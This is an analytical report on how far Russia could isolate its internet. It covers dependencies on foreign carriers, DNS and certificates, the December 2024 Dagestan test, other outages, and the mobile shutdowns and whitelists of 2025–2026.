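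Phokeer argues in *How Isolated is the Russian Internet?* that isolating the Russian internet completely is "nearly impossible" because it has thousands of networks, multiple gateways and a decentralised market of providers. This is convincing if "completely" means cutting every connection, including small private lines and satellite terminals, but the authorities could still stop most foreign traffic where it crosses the border.

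Closing every foreign link in 2017 would have cut off Russia's Kaliningrad region, which lies between Poland and Lithuania. At the time, its 22 towns could reach the rest of the country only through foreign networks. Rostelecom laid an undersea cable to the region in 2021, so Kaliningrad could now stay connected, but a fault on that cable during isolation would be serious.

Isolation would also affect Russia's neighbours. LACNIC found that internet users in Kazakhstan depended heavily on two Russian carriers, Vimpelcom and MegaFon. To avoid disrupting those users' service, Roskomnadzor would have to let foreign traffic cross Russia while keeping it away from Russian users, which is harder than switching off the cables.

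### Iran's few gateways

*Russia and Iran Build Sovereign, State-Controlled Internets* (Real Clear World, 2026) describes the two governments as cooperating on internet control, but their networks have very different structures. *The geopolitics behind the routes data travel* (Salamatian, Douzet and colleagues, 2021) found 472 Iranian networks with 643 connections among themselves and only 79 to foreign networks. Three state-controlled organisations carried most of Iran's traffic abroad.

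Salamatian and colleagues compare Iran's network to a tree. Private providers are the branches and have many connections to one another, but their foreign traffic must pass through a state-owned trunk. In November 2019 Iran cut off most foreign traffic within 24 hours while its domestic network kept running.

Madory (2026, *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting*) counts two gateways in Iran. One, the state telecoms company, handles the vast majority of traffic, and the other began as a university network. On 9 January 2026, the day after the national shutdown began, universities got several hours of service through the second gateway. Having few gateways therefore helps a government grant exceptions as well as cut traffic.

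Iran's next shutdown, which began on 28 February, came to include many exceptions. The number of Iranian networks visible from abroad fell from 489 to 72, then rose to 218 by mid-April, according to IPinfo (2026). *Iran's Internet Blackout* (Madory, 2026) reports that mobile operators were by then selling unfiltered "Pro Internet" SIM cards to selected customers. Although Iran had been building its domestic network since at least 2012, some businesses and officials still needed the global internet.

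Russia's networks rely on several large carriers rather than a single one. In 2019, seven Russian carriers each had more than 2,200 networks that depended on them directly or through an intermediary, according to Qrator. The largest, Vimpelcom, had 3,083. These groups overlap because many networks buy from two or more carriers. An order to Rostelecom alone would therefore achieve little, since its customers could switch to their other supplier, but an order to all seven would probably affect most of the country's networks.

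### When Cogent and Lumen withdrew

Cogent is one of the few carriers large enough to pay nobody for transit. On 3 March 2022, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, it told its Russian customers that it would end their service at 17:00 GMT the next day. Madory (2022), in *Cogent and Lumen curtail operations in Russia*, recorded that TransTelecom and VEON, Vimpelcom's owner, lost their Cogent connections at 17:05. Rostelecom and MegaFon still had theirs three days later.

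Lumen supplied more international transit to Russia than any other carrier. It first said it would stop selling new services there, and on 8 March Krebs on Security (2022) reported its withdrawal. The effect was not immediately obvious in the routing data. Between 1 February and 19 March, Lumen lost seven Russian neighbours and gained two, according to LACNIC. Arelion, a Swedish carrier, lost 13 and gained six, so some of these changes may have been ordinary turnover.

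Transit contracts typically run for a year, so part of the effect probably came later. Chatzivasileiou and colleagues found that the number of foreign networks selling transit to Russian networks had fallen from about 200 to 157 by October 2023.

The London exchange point LINX also disconnected Rostelecom and MegaFon. LACNIC's measurements show that at about 16:00 UTC on 11 March, traffic that had entered Russia through MegaFon's port there began to arrive through other ports in London and exchange points in Amsterdam and Frankfurt. About a quarter of the paths still used MegaFon, and the others moved to Vimpelcom, Rostelecom, TransTelecom and RETN. The destinations stayed reachable.

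Delays on Rostelecom and TransTelecom began to rise and fall with the time of day, which usually means links are getting congested. The remaining carriers could replace the lost routes more easily than the lost capacity.

These withdrawals are only weak evidence that Russia's network could run on its own, because Russians could still reach foreign servers by other routes. New links have also appeared since. *Bharti Airtel starts peering in Russia* (Bhatia, 2024) reports that India's Airtel had registered a 100-gigabit port at the Moscow exchange MSK-IX.

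### The 133 networks that left

Phokeer writes that 133 autonomous systems left "the Russian ecosystem" between October 2021 and January 2022. None of these networks was Russian, and they left before the invasion, although Phokeer mentions them in a passage about companies leaving Russia over the war.

Chatzivasileiou and colleagues tracked foreign networks at exchange points and similar facilities in Russia. Of the 133 that disconnected, 86 were Ukrainian, six were American and 41 came from other countries. The total was 18.3 times the average for the other periods studied. The researchers attribute the disconnections to poor relations between Russia and Ukraine and to preparations for a possible invasion.

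A Ukrainian provider that leaves a Moscow exchange point can still reach Russian sites through transit, though perhaps by a longer route. The 133 departures therefore made Russia's connections less direct but did not cut anyone off. The exact dates of the departures are uncertain because the study relied on membership databases that can be out of date. These databases still listed one Ukrainian exchange point as active long after it was destroyed.

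The decline continued after the invasion. Russian exchange points and facilities had 1,355 member networks in April 2021 and 1,064 in October 2023. The number of foreign networks exchanging traffic directly with Russian ones fell to 2,329 by July 2022, which left fewer connections to close in a disconnection, but still a great many.

Exchange points outside Russia showed little damage. *The Effect of the Russian-Ukrainian Conflict from the Perspective of Internet eXchanges* (Trusin, Bertholdo and Santanna, 2022) compared the Russian networks visible at five of them on 19 February and 29 April 2022. On average, 10.94% of the networks had disappeared, but this figure gives equal weight to exchanges of very different sizes. Seattle lost 61 of 419 networks, while the Australian exchange lost 117 of 3,749. Across all five combined, the loss was 5.4%. Enough other Russian networks appeared during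 the same weeks that the total grew.

### Finding a site without foreign DNS servers

After a cut, users would still need the DNS to look up the addresses of Russian sites. Ukraine tried to exploit this dependency in 2022, when its deputy prime minister asked ICANN to revoke .ru, .рф and .su and to shut down four root servers in Russia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Revisit of the Domain Name System After Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine* (2022). ICANN refused. An open letter on the NANOG mailing list warned that removing a country's top-level domain would hurt civilians inside and outside Russia but barely affect military networks.

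Root servers inside Russia could keep answering after a cut, at least for a while. The list they hold is a small file that anyone can copy. But its digital signatures expire after about two weeks, so DNS servers that check them would start rejecting an old copy. Russia would have to turn off the check or sign the list itself.

Each site also depends on its own name servers. *Where .ru?* (Jonker, Akiwate and colleagues, 2022) examined nearly five years of daily records for the roughly five million names ending in .ru and .рф. In May 2022, 73.9% had all their name servers in Russia, up from 67.0% in June 2017. Of the rest, domains with some servers in Russia could survive a disconnection, but those with only foreign servers could not.

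Even a name server inside Russia could become hard to find after a cut if its own name ends in .com. To get its address, a DNS server may first have to ask the .com servers, which the cut could put out of reach. In May 2022, 24.7% of Russian domains used at least one name server with a .com name, up 7.5 percentage points over five years in which the government was promoting internet independence.

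The national domain name system is supposed to solve such problems. In March 2022, Alena Epifanova told Meyer for *Russia’s denying that it’s about to cut itself off* (2022) that some providers still had not connected to it. They were paying fines instead because they feared that it would disrupt their networks.

Many more providers may have connected to the national system by 2026, but a provider can connect and still send its customers' queries elsewhere, so the number connected wouldn't show whether the system could work alone. A better test would be to block a region's access to foreign name servers, send all of its queries to the national system, and count the failures.

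### The .ru failure of January 2024

On 30 January 2024, many .ru sites became unreachable for a few hours, although nobody had cut Russia's foreign links. The cause was a fault in the .ru domain's DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures that lets DNS servers check that nobody has altered an answer. Servers that made this check rejected genuine answers for .ru names, so many people in Russia and abroad couldn't find the sites, even though the sites and cables were still working.

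This failure began inside Russia, so bringing more of the system under Russian control would not have prevented it. A national system that every provider had to use might even make such a fault worse, because one bad file could affect them all. But a separately managed copy could serve as a backup if operators noticed the fault before copying it. Much depends on whether the national system is a separate source or just copies the first.

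### Certificates that would run out

Jonker and colleagues call website certificates Russia's one area of significant exposure. When a browser opens a secure site, it checks a certificate showing that the site controls its domain name. Certificate authorities issue these certificates, and the browser accepts only those from authorities it trusts.

Before the invasion, the American non-profit Let's Encrypt issued 91.58% of new certificates for .ru and .рф domains. Its share rose to 99.23% after the first months of sanctions, because six of the ten main certificate authorities had stopped issuing certificates for those domains. DigiCert and Sectigo also cancelled every certificate they had issued to sanctioned Russian domains, 472 in all.

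Existing certificates would keep working for a while after a cut. Let's Encrypt normally issues them for 90 days, and many sites renew them automatically with about 30 days left. If renewals are spread evenly, large numbers of certificates would start expiring about a month after a cut. Half would have expired after two months and nearly all after three. Let's Encrypt plans to shorten the term to 45 days by 2028, which would make certificates expire sooner after a cut.

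Russia set up a state certificate authority in March 2022. By the middle of May, scans had found only 170 of its certificates in use. The figure is a minimum because scans miss some sites, but other authorities had issued more than 800,000 certificates for Russian domains over the same period. The big international browsers didn't trust the Russian authority, so users had to install its root certificate themselves or switch to a Russian browser such as Yandex's.

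Certificates are easy to issue, so their number can grow quickly. Getting browsers to accept them takes longer, and the best time to do it is before the network is cut off, while people can still download software from foreign app stores. Users have good reason to hesitate, because once a browser trusts a state authority, officials could issue a false certificate for a foreign mail service and use it to read private messages.

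### Hosting, cloud services, updates and payments

About 71% of .ru and .рф domains were hosted entirely in Russia in 2017, and the share rose only slightly after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. This is a good starting position for isolation, though the figure counts every domain equally, including empty pages held for resale and bank websites.

Foreign hosting companies reacted differently to the war. Sedo, a German company, was serving 164,000 Russian domains on 8 March 2022, and 98% of them had moved elsewhere by late May, many to Serverel in the Netherlands. Cloudflare stayed, kept 94% of its 315,000 Russian domains and gained another 34,000. Hetzner, also German, ended its contracts with customers in Russia in January 2024, according to Phokeer.

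A site that moves from Germany to the Netherlands is no longer affected by its old supplier's decisions, but Russian users would still lose access to it if Russia disconnected its network from the global internet. Jonker and colleagues found little sign that Russian site owners moved their services to Russia before they were forced to.

Business software in foreign clouds may be harder to replace than a website, which a company can copy in an afternoon, because moving years of customer records into a different program may take months. Amazon, Microsoft and Google stopped selling cloud services to new Russian customers in 2022 but didn't immediately cut off existing customers.

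The loss of software updates would be less noticeable, because most phones and computers would keep working without Apple, Google or Microsoft. But their security flaws would go unpatched, which would undermine a measure meant to protect the country from hackers, since any already inside its networks could exploit those flaws.

Card payments are more likely to keep working. A domestic system processes them within Russia, and cards with Visa and Mastercard logos kept working there after both companies withdrew in March 2022. But a payment can fail if the bank sends its confirmation as a phone notification, because those usually go through Apple's or Google's servers. Sending the confirmation by text message would avoid this problem.

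### A shop's website after the cut

A shop in Perm that sells kettles online could have a website that runs on a server in Moscow but includes several foreign components, which the developer used because they were free and easy to add. The owner might still believe that the business is entirely Russian.

| What the customer does | What the site relies on | After a national cut |
|---|---|---|
| Enters the shop's address | A name server in Moscow whose own name ends in .com | Works from stored answers, then may fail within hours or days |
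| Opens a secure connection | A Let's Encrypt certificate | Works until the certificate expires, probably one to three months later |
| Looks at the kettles | Text and pictures on the Moscow server | Works |
| Puts one in the basket | A script from a foreign delivery network | Fails at once, unless the browser has stored the script |
| Proves that they are human | A test run by Google | Fails at once |
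| Pays by card | A Russian bank and the domestic payment system | Works if the confirmation comes by text message |
| Waits for delivery | Order software in a foreign cloud | The order never reaches the warehouse |

A customer could therefore see the kettles but not buy one. If the shop removed the CAPTCHA and copied the basket script to its own server, it could take payments again, but warehouse staff still wouldn't know what to send.

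This shop would count as Russian in Jonker and colleagues' figures for both hosting and name-server location. Those figures cover the server that delivers the main page, not the scripts the page loads or the software behind it, so they probably make the Runet look more self-sufficient than it is.

A ten-minute cut would reveal the problems with the basket and the human test. To find the rest, the owner would need a much longer cut or a careful inventory of everything the site uses.

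### The letter of March 2022

The government asked for part of such an inventory soon after the invasion. A letter that appeared to come from Andrei Chernenko, a deputy digital minister, told state-owned sites to make changes by 11 March 2022. According to Meyer, they had to move to Russian hosting, use DNS servers in Russia and remove scripts loaded from abroad, such as banners and visitor counters.

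Some readers took this as preparation for disconnecting the country. The ministry denied this and said the letter was about cyberattacks. Epifanova found that explanation plausible, and Russian sites were under heavy attack at the time. An attacker who takes over a visitor counter hosted abroad can change every page that loads it, so removing the counter makes sense even if Russia never disconnects.

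The same changes would help a site survive isolation. The letter is therefore better evidence that officials knew about these dependencies than that they intended to cut the network off. It also covered only state sites, so a tax office that followed it might have stayed online after a cut, but the shop in Perm would still have had a broken basket.

Private companies have had stronger reasons to move to Russian servers since the filtering of Cloudflare began in June 2025. Losing customers may have pushed more shops to move than the letter did. But a shop that moved only its pages could still be loading its shopping basket from abroad.

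## Regional cut-offs and unexplained outages from 2023 to 2025

In December 2024, people in Dagestan, a republic of about three million on the Caspian Sea, lost access to most foreign websites and apps for about a day, and Roskomnadzor confirmed that it was running a test. There is no comparable evidence that earlier tests isolated ordinary users. Journalists and campaigners have blamed tests for several other outages since 2023, sometimes with little evidence other than the date.

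### How to tell a drill from a breakdown

Russian networks fail fairly often and the law requires an exercise every year, so some failures will fall close to an exercise by chance. An outage is more likely to be a drill the more of these conditions it meets:

1. Someone in authority gave notice of an exercise beforehand.
2. Roskomnadzor or an operator confirmed that an exercise caused the disruption.
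3. The outage happened when and where the exercise did.
4. Measurements or the pattern of failures fit isolation, with foreign services failing while Russian ones mostly work.
5. No other cause, such as a cut cable or a cyberattack, explains the failures better.

A regulator's confirmation that it caused an outage deserves the most weight, because it has little to gain from taking the blame. A lack of notice counts for much less, because Human Rights Watch (2025) found that the authorities had consistently failed to publish the yearly schedule of exercises, although the law requires it. The number of exercises is also uncertain. Human Rights Watch counts at least seven since December 2019, while Meduza's *Russia's federal censorship agency plans 'routine' tests disconnecting the Russian Internet* (2024) listed only those of 2019, 2021 and 2023.

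Each failure during an exercise needs the same scrutiny, because a ticket website can crash on the day of a real drill for unrelated reasons. The airline failure of December 2019, for example, has only its date in common with that month's exercise.

### The night of 4 to 5 July 2023

In September 2022 a representative of the FSB's centre for computer incidents said that the state had seriously considered cutting off the Runet because of the cyberattacks that followed the invasion of Ukraine. RBC, which had also broken the story of the 2021 exercise, reported that the "international Internet was turned off" at some point on the night of 4–5 July 2023. *Russia briefly turned off ‘international’ internet*, a summary by the state-run broadcaster RT, says that RBC relied on sources in the telecoms industry. A Roskomnadzor representative told RBC that the exercises "were successful" but would not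 explain their purpose.

One telecoms executive compared the drill to shooting at a mannequin in a bulletproof vest. The comparison suits a laboratory test but not a live cut, which affects real users.

Users' experiences suggest a real disconnection of some kind. Bailey, Mappes and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 7, 2023*, a daily report from the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, that Russians reportedly lost access to Google and Wikipedia but could still open sites on Russian servers. The mobile operators Megafon and Beeline reported outages. The think tank concluded that Russia had disconnected "at least partially".

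How long the test lasted is unclear. The Strategist's *Putin’s quest to disconnect Russia from the global internet* (2023) says it lasted "a few hours" and dates it to 2 July, but the RT article it links to supports neither detail. Outside monitors would almost certainly have detected a national cut that long, yet Phokeer, writing for the Internet Society eleven months later, saw little evidence to confirm reports that Russia had tried to disconnect itself. A cut that lasted a few minutes or affected only some operators would fit this evidence better.

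Bailey and colleagues thought the test had probably also cut off Russian Railways and Rosselkhoznadzor, the state veterinary and agricultural inspectorate. In Scientific American's *Russia Is Trying to Leave the Internet and Build Its Own*, Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital-rights group Access Now, took the railway failure as a sign that "something didn't go as planned" and doubted the official claim that the test had succeeded.

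Antoniuk's *Russian railway site allegedly taken down by Ukrainian hackers* reports that the railway company instead blamed a "massive" cyberattack for taking down its website and app. The IT Army of Ukraine, a hacktivist group, claimed responsibility. The system was down for at least six hours, and passengers could buy tickets only at stations. Both parties had reasons to favor this explanation, since the company could blame an enemy and the hackers could take credit. But the claim is plausible because the railway had suffered a similar attack earlier in the war.

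It is also hard to see how a foreign attack could have continued during six hours of isolation. Such attacks usually flood a site with junk traffic, and cutting Russia's foreign links would have blocked any traffic from abroad. The cyberattack is therefore the better explanation for the railway's problems, but it does not explain those at Rosselkhoznadzor, which could still be a side effect of the test.

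### Dagestan, 6 to 7 December 2024

On 13 November, the Central Bank wrote to financial institutions about the next test, which was planned for December and more than three weeks away, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Ramps Up Internet Censorship*. The letter said that Roskomnadzor would disable access to the foreign internet "in certain regions". One purpose of the test was to find information systems that depended on resources outside the Runet, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *In russia training on disconnection from global internet planned for december* (2024).

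The journalist Dmitry Kolezev made the letter public. Roskomnadzor then told the newspaper Kommersant that such exercises were routine and did not affect regular users. It did not say which regions it had chosen.

On Friday 6 December the telecoms company Ellco told its subscribers in Dagestan that access to some sites and services had been limited since 16:00. www1.ru's *Roskomnadzor disconnected part of Russia from the foreign Internet in test mode* (2024) quotes the notice, in which Ellco attributed the limits to Roskomnadzor's exercises "to practice scenarios for disconnecting access to the foreign segment of the ...". Ellco said it could not influence the situation and that service might return by 16:00 on Saturday.

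Outside measurements match this timetable. The monitoring group NetBlocks recorded a disruption of about 24 hours in Dagestan, according to The Record's *Russia disrupts internet access in multiple regions to test ‘sovereign internet’* (2024). NetBlocks could show that connectivity fell and recovered, but it relied on Roskomnadzor's description for the cause.

Tom's Guide's *Russia disrupts internet connection across several regions* reports that Roskomnadzor confirmed a test in Dagestan on those two days. The regulator told the news agency Interfax that specialists were evaluating replacement infrastructure and identifying systems that relied on foreign networks, according to Xataka On's *Russia Has a New, Digital Iron Curtain*. The evidence of a test in Chechnya and Ingushetia is weaker. Users there described the same problems on the same days, and the Dagestani newspaper Chernovik reported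 them, but the regulator's confirmation and the NetBlocks measurement cover only Dagestan. Even so, the same test probably included all three republics.

### What stopped working in the North Caucasus

Users lost access to YouTube, Google, WhatsApp and Telegram. Most VPNs also failed, which points to isolation from the global internet rather than ordinary filtering. Roskomsvoboda, a Russian digital-rights group, told TechRadar that some VPN apps kept working (*Russia disconnects several regions from the global internet*, 2024). Either the block was incomplete or those apps connected to servers elsewhere in Russia that still had their own foreign links.

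Telegram outages are a poor indicator of the December drill, because people in Dagestan, Chechnya, Ingushetia and neighbouring Stavropol had reported since October that the app was blocked. At that time the head of one Dagestani provider advised customers to use a VPN, according to DOSH's *The regions of the North Caucasus Federal District tested blocking the foreign*. The regional digital ministry said there was no problem. Five months later its minister, Yuri Gamzatov, acknowledged the block and called it a security measure rather than an experiment, according to The New Times' *Dagestan authorities reported the blocking of Telegram in the republic* (2025). The December event differed from the earlier filtering in that users also lost access to Google and most VPNs.

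Some Russian services broke too. Parts of Yandex, the largest Russian search and services company, were unavailable, and some people could not order a taxi through its app. Yandex's servers elsewhere in Russia still had foreign connections that day, so the fault must have been somewhere between the phone and those servers, or between the phone and something abroad that the app needed. The filters may have treated some of Yandex's addresses as foreign, or the app may load a component from a foreign company.

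Complaints to a Russian outage-tracking site rose 26-fold in a day, and more than 60% of them came from Dagestan. People there could presumably still open the site, which is weak evidence that domestic traffic was flowing. The site also received complaints from Moscow, Krasnodar and Volgograd. Those complaints may have been about unrelated faults, but Human Rights Watch warns that a cut aimed at one region may spread to others that share its infrastructure.

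Human Rights Watch says that the state runs these tests directly through the TSPU and that operators have no control over them. Ellco's notice is consistent with that. Most of the devices are close to customers, so Roskomnadzor could have set those in one republic to drop foreign packets without interfering with the country's cross-border lines.

The choice of region caused more argument than the method. The Institute for the Study of War thought that Roskomnadzor had picked Muslim-majority republics with a recent history of unrest so that it could cut them off from services such as Telegram in a crisis. Novoye Delo, a Dagestani newspaper, had suggested before the test that Moscow might use the North Caucasus as a testing ground. Another possible reason is that a mistake in Makhachkala, Dagestan's capital, would cost the Russian economy much less than one in Moscow.

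What failed during the test partly supports the think tank's interpretation. The authorities could already block Telegram in Dagestan, but residents could get around the block with a VPN. Cutting off all foreign traffic prevents most of this VPN use, which would help the authorities during a protest, whether or not it was the reason for the test.

### The cloud failure of 29 November 2024

On the evening of 29 November, a week before the Dagestan test, many Russian services failed across the country. The Italian news agency AGI reported trouble at 19:00 Moscow time with Yandex's food delivery, the supermarket chain Magnit, the clothing retailer Lamoda and Burger King, among others. UNN's *In the Russian Federation, there was a massive failure* adds the mobile operator MTS and two banks, MTS Bank and Alfa-Bank. Aeroflot struggled to issue, change and refund tickets because of problems in the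 Leonardo booking system, though check-in still worked.

The reported failures did not look like a drill, although it was natural to suspect one because the Central Bank's letter was only two weeks old. The letter had given December as the date, and isolation should disrupt foreign services most, whereas these failures were at Russian companies, including a burger chain and a supermarket.

Roskomnadzor blamed a technical problem at a cloud service. Yandex said its cloud business, Yandex Cloud, had lost network connectivity. Companies with nothing else in common could have failed together because they all rented computers from the same supplier. Rostec, the state corporation that spoke for Leonardo, blamed the booking trouble on the wider failure of Russian digital services and said the system was working normally again, according to Russian Aviation (2024).

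Yandex's admission is fairly convincing because it reflected badly on the company's cloud business. The failure also shows that hosting services in Russia does not make them independent of one another.

### Two national outages and the filtering equipment

On 27 February 2024, users of all the major Russian providers had trouble with WhatsApp, Telegram, Viber and Gosuslugi, the state services portal. Some observers linked the outage to a drill. The next day, Anton Tkachev, a deputy chair of the Duma's information committee, said that Roskomnadzor had been adjusting the settings of the TSPU.

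In a similar outage on 14 January 2025, most websites and online services stopped working from 17:10 to 17:40 Moscow time, according to bne IntelliNews' *RuNet sees its second big outage since January* (2025). Roskomnadzor first said it did not know the cause. About an hour later, it announced that it had found and fixed "a brief connectivity issue", according to Meduza's *Internet users in Russia report widespread service outages* (2025).

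Global Voices' *Shutting down the net* (2025) called both the January outage and the Dagestan test a "demo-session" of the state's power to shut the internet down completely. But bne IntelliNews attributed the January outage to a failed update by Roskomnadzor. An anonymous blogger who writes a Telegram channel about blocking told Human Rights Watch that a TSPU update was to blame and that service returned once traffic bypassed the equipment. The Russian technology site CNews reported that YouTube, which the authorities had been slowing down, began to work after the outage, as would be expected if traffic were temporarily bypassing the filters.

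State websites also failed in January, which would be odd if the outage was meant to show that Russia's internet can work without the outside world. A bad update is the simpler explanation. If that was the cause, a single mistake in the filtering equipment stopped much of the country's domestic traffic for half an hour.

### Rostelecom's wired customers, November 2025

The hardest case began on 15 November 2025, when home internet from Rostelecom failed in the Vladimir, Ivanovo, Kostroma and Yaroslavl regions. Charter 97's *Interruptions With Wired Internet Started In Russia* (2025) reports that the company said "third parties" had damaged a backbone line in Yaroslavl. That explanation is plausible for those four regions because they are neighbours.

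Customers also lost service in Murmansk in the Arctic, Yamalo-Nenets in northern Siberia and part of Krasnodar in the south. By the next morning, complaints were arriving from nine more regions, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia faces massive internet blackout in 10 regions amid new state control* (2025). One was Amur, on the Chinese border, thousands of kilometres from Yaroslavl. One damaged line could hardly have caused all these problems, though several ordinary faults might have.

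The Russian outlet Sota reported that subscribers could still open sites on the government's whitelist. A damaged cable would have cut off those sites too. Online.ua's *Wired internet outages have begun in Russia* therefore listed a failed isolation exercise and a central filtering command as possible causes, along with a large equipment failure. *russia Is Speeding up Digital Isolation, Bringing a New “Iron Curtain” Closer* (2025), from Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, went further, treating the outages as part of a deliberate policy, but the agency belongs to a country at war with Russia.

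At least two things could have produced the same reports without any deliberate restriction of fixed lines. When home Wi-Fi fails, a phone switches to mobile data, which the authorities in many regions were by then restricting to the whitelist. Someone who didn't notice the switch would think the fixed line had been limited to approved sites. The whitelist also consists largely of big Russian services, which often keep copies of their content inside operators' networks and so may stay reachable more often than small sites when the backbone is damaged.

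A test from a computer with only a wired connection could have ruled out the first explanation. Traffic graphs for each region would also help, because a central command should cause sudden drops in the affected regions at the same moment, while separate faults should not. A full shutdown is usually obvious in such graphs. When Tanzania cut its internet in October 2025, traffic fell by more than 90%, according to Cloudflare.

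Analysts disagree about whether the authorities use the whitelist on fixed lines. OSW's *The Great Russian Firewall* (2025), a study from a Polish state research centre, says that in 2024 and 2025 the authorities regularly shut down both mobile and fixed internet in selected regions and left only approved sites available. Interfax (2026) reported in March 2026 that Rostelecom "categorically denies" plans to do this to home internet, after similar rumours about southern Russia. The denial came four months after the November outages and was not about them.

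A whitelist test is plausible. According to The Moscow Times' *In Moscow a week of mobile internet shutdowns* (2026), a source in the digital ministry told RBC in March 2026 that mobile outages in Moscow were a test of blocking everything not on the whitelist. The source said such testing had been under way in the regions for some time. But a whitelist test on Rostelecom's lines would not have been a test of isolating Russia's internet.

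### The cases compared

| Outage | Notice | Official confirmation | Match with a known exercise | Signs of isolation | Other explanation | Most likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, foreign sites | None known | Of an exercise, not of a cut | Yes | User reports | None convincing | A drill with a brief or partial cut |
| July 2023, Russian Railways | None known | No | In time only | None | Cyberattack | Not the drill |
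| July 2023, Rosselkhoznadzor | None known | No | In time only | None | None known | Unresolved |
| 27 February 2024 | None known | No | No | Weak | Changes to TSPU settings | Filtering error |
| 29 November 2024 | For December | No | No | None | Fault at Yandex Cloud | Cloud failure |
| December 2024, Dagestan | Yes, without place or day | Yes | Yes | Measured disruption, foreign services and most VPNs lost | Only for Telegram | A drill |
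| December 2024, Chechnya and Ingushetia | Yes, without place or day | No | In time, and next to Dagestan | User reports | Only for Telegram | Probably the same drill |
| 14 January 2025 | None known | No | No | Weak | TSPU update | Failed update |
| November 2025, Rostelecom | None known | No | No | Disputed | Damaged line, for four regions | Unresolved |

### What a regional cut leaves untested

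The Dagestan test belongs to the fourth of the five levels, tests on a live region. It showed that Roskomnadzor could block most foreign traffic to a large population for a day, on a set schedule, and then restore it.

Suppose a customer in Makhachkala had tried to buy a kettle that day from the shop in Perm. The basket script and Google's CAPTCHA would have failed, because the customer's browser has to load both from abroad. If the owner had replaced them beforehand, the purchase would have gone through, because the shop's server in Moscow could still reach the foreign cloud that runs its order software. The regional cut would therefore not have revealed that the shop could not operate during a national one.

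Regional tests therefore reveal much more about what phones and browsers need from abroad than about what servers need. Results for banks are particularly misleading, because a bank's app in Dagestan connects to computers in Moscow, which kept all their foreign links, and the bank had three weeks to prepare.

A day was also too short to reveal slower problems such as expiring certificates, and a server in Moscow could have renewed those as usual. The test didn't require anyone to close the lines that cross Russia's border. Failures might also grow faster than the population affected, because apps that can't reach a server usually keep trying, and servers that can handle repeated requests from three million people might not handle them from the whole country.

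Roskomnadzor has said it looked for systems that rely on foreign networks, but Human Rights Watch found that the authorities had not disclosed the results of the drills. To find the dependencies that the Dagestan test missed, engineers would have to cut the foreign links of the servers in Moscow as well. They could do this for one bank at a time, but each test would involve that bank's customers all over Russia.

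## What shutdowns of mobile internet have cost since 2025

The authorities have not said what any of their isolation exercises cost, and the one they confirmed in a live region lasted only a day, in December 2024. The mobile internet shutdowns that began in May 2025 are far better documented, because they have hit most of the country and the people affected have described what stopped working. Officials describe these shutdowns as a defence against Ukrainian drones, not as drills, although the Moscow outages of March 2026 reportedly also tested the whitelist.

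Mobile shutdowns are a poor guide to the cost of isolating the national internet because they break different things. A card terminal that connects through a SIM card fails in a mobile shutdown, even if the bank is next door, but would probably work in isolation. A company that keeps its accounts in a foreign cloud can still reach them over its office line during a mobile shutdown, but would lose them in isolation. A day of isolation could therefore cost more or less than a day without mobile internet, and nobody can convert one figure into the other. The shutdowns are better evidence of how people cope without a network they relied on, and of whether the services the state wants to keep running stay up when everything around them is cut.

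### How many shutdowns there have been

Na Svyazi, an independent Russian monitoring project, recorded 69 shutdowns in May 2025, 655 in June and 2,099 in July. The increase followed Operation Spiderweb on 1 June, in which Ukraine attacked air bases deep inside Russia with drones guided over mobile networks.

The project combines official announcements with complaints from users. According to Meduza's *Mapping Russia's Internet blackouts* (2025), it runs a technical check on each complaint and counts only disruptions that affect more than one operator, which excludes most ordinary faults. The count misses places with too few users to complain. It also treats each shutdown as one event, so it gives little indication of how many people lost service or for how long. The Omsk region, whose capital is more than 2,500 kilometres from Ukraine, had serious disruptions for nearly all of June.

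Whether July's total was a world record, as Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) called it, depends on how shutdowns are counted. Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*, an annual report from a VPN review site, merges similar simultaneous outages and lists 57 shutdowns in Russia for the whole year. The Russian investigative outlet The Insider counted nearly 12,000 between May and late December, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. On the worst day, 20 August, shutdowns affected 75 regions. Nizhny Novgorod had 202 days with a shutdown, Rostov 200 and Moscow 199.

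The pace of shutdowns has not slowed much. Russian Election Monitor's *Internet Down, Voting On* (2026) puts the number at around 2,000 a month since mid-2025, and local monitors reported restrictions in 59 regions on 21 September 2026.

More than 60% of mobile internet sessions in the first half of 2026 involved some restriction, according to Kommersant figures reported by CNews. The whitelist was the most common restriction but not the only one, although the CNews headline says that all of these sessions ran on it. The share of people's time online that was restricted could be well below 60%, because a phone that keeps losing its connection may start many short sessions.

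### Moscow and St Petersburg in 2026

In early March 2026 the authorities partly shut down mobile internet in Moscow and St Petersburg and announced similar measures for the region around Moscow, according to OSW's *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026).

Accounts differ on how long this lasted. Antoniuk reports nearly a week of disruption in central Moscow. ISDP (2026), a Swedish think tank, says that mobile internet and cellular access were restricted in both cities for almost three weeks. Both could be right if the centre lost service completely for a week while milder restrictions lasted longer elsewhere. In a nationwide March poll by the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, 77% of respondents reported problems with mobile internet in the past month.

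The three days of restrictions in October were more orderly. The digital ministry gave a day's notice that mobile internet might stop inside the Third Ring Road, a motorway around central Moscow, from 11:30 on the first two days and from 9:30 on the third. It told CNews that the restrictions were meant to protect the summits of gas-exporting countries and of Russian and African leaders. The radio station Business FM reported that phones in the centre could mostly reach only whitelisted sites on the first day. Afterwards, Vedomosti wrote that subscribers and businesses were adapting to the shutdowns.

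The unexplained disruption of 23 November may not belong with these events, because it affected home internet too. Meduza also reported trouble with messaging apps during the disruption.

### Who gets on the whitelist

The authorities introduced the whitelist in September 2025. Unlike ordinary filtering, it blocks everything that is not listed. According to CNews, it held a few dozen sites in August 2026, and the number varied by operator. Some banks are on it, but Sberbank and several other big ones were still missing after almost a year. CNews wrote that operators could not yet provide access to Sberbank during a shutdown, which suggests that the obstacle is technical as well as administrative.

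The ministry says that the list contains the most popular and socially important services. According to the technology blog Android Insider, it was unclear to users how the ministry chose them, and in October 2026 the ministry was preparing rules for the selection. A lot of money depends on those rules. During a shutdown, someone on a bus in Perm can buy a kettle from a listed marketplace but can't open a local kettle shop's website, even if the site is hosted entirely in Russia.

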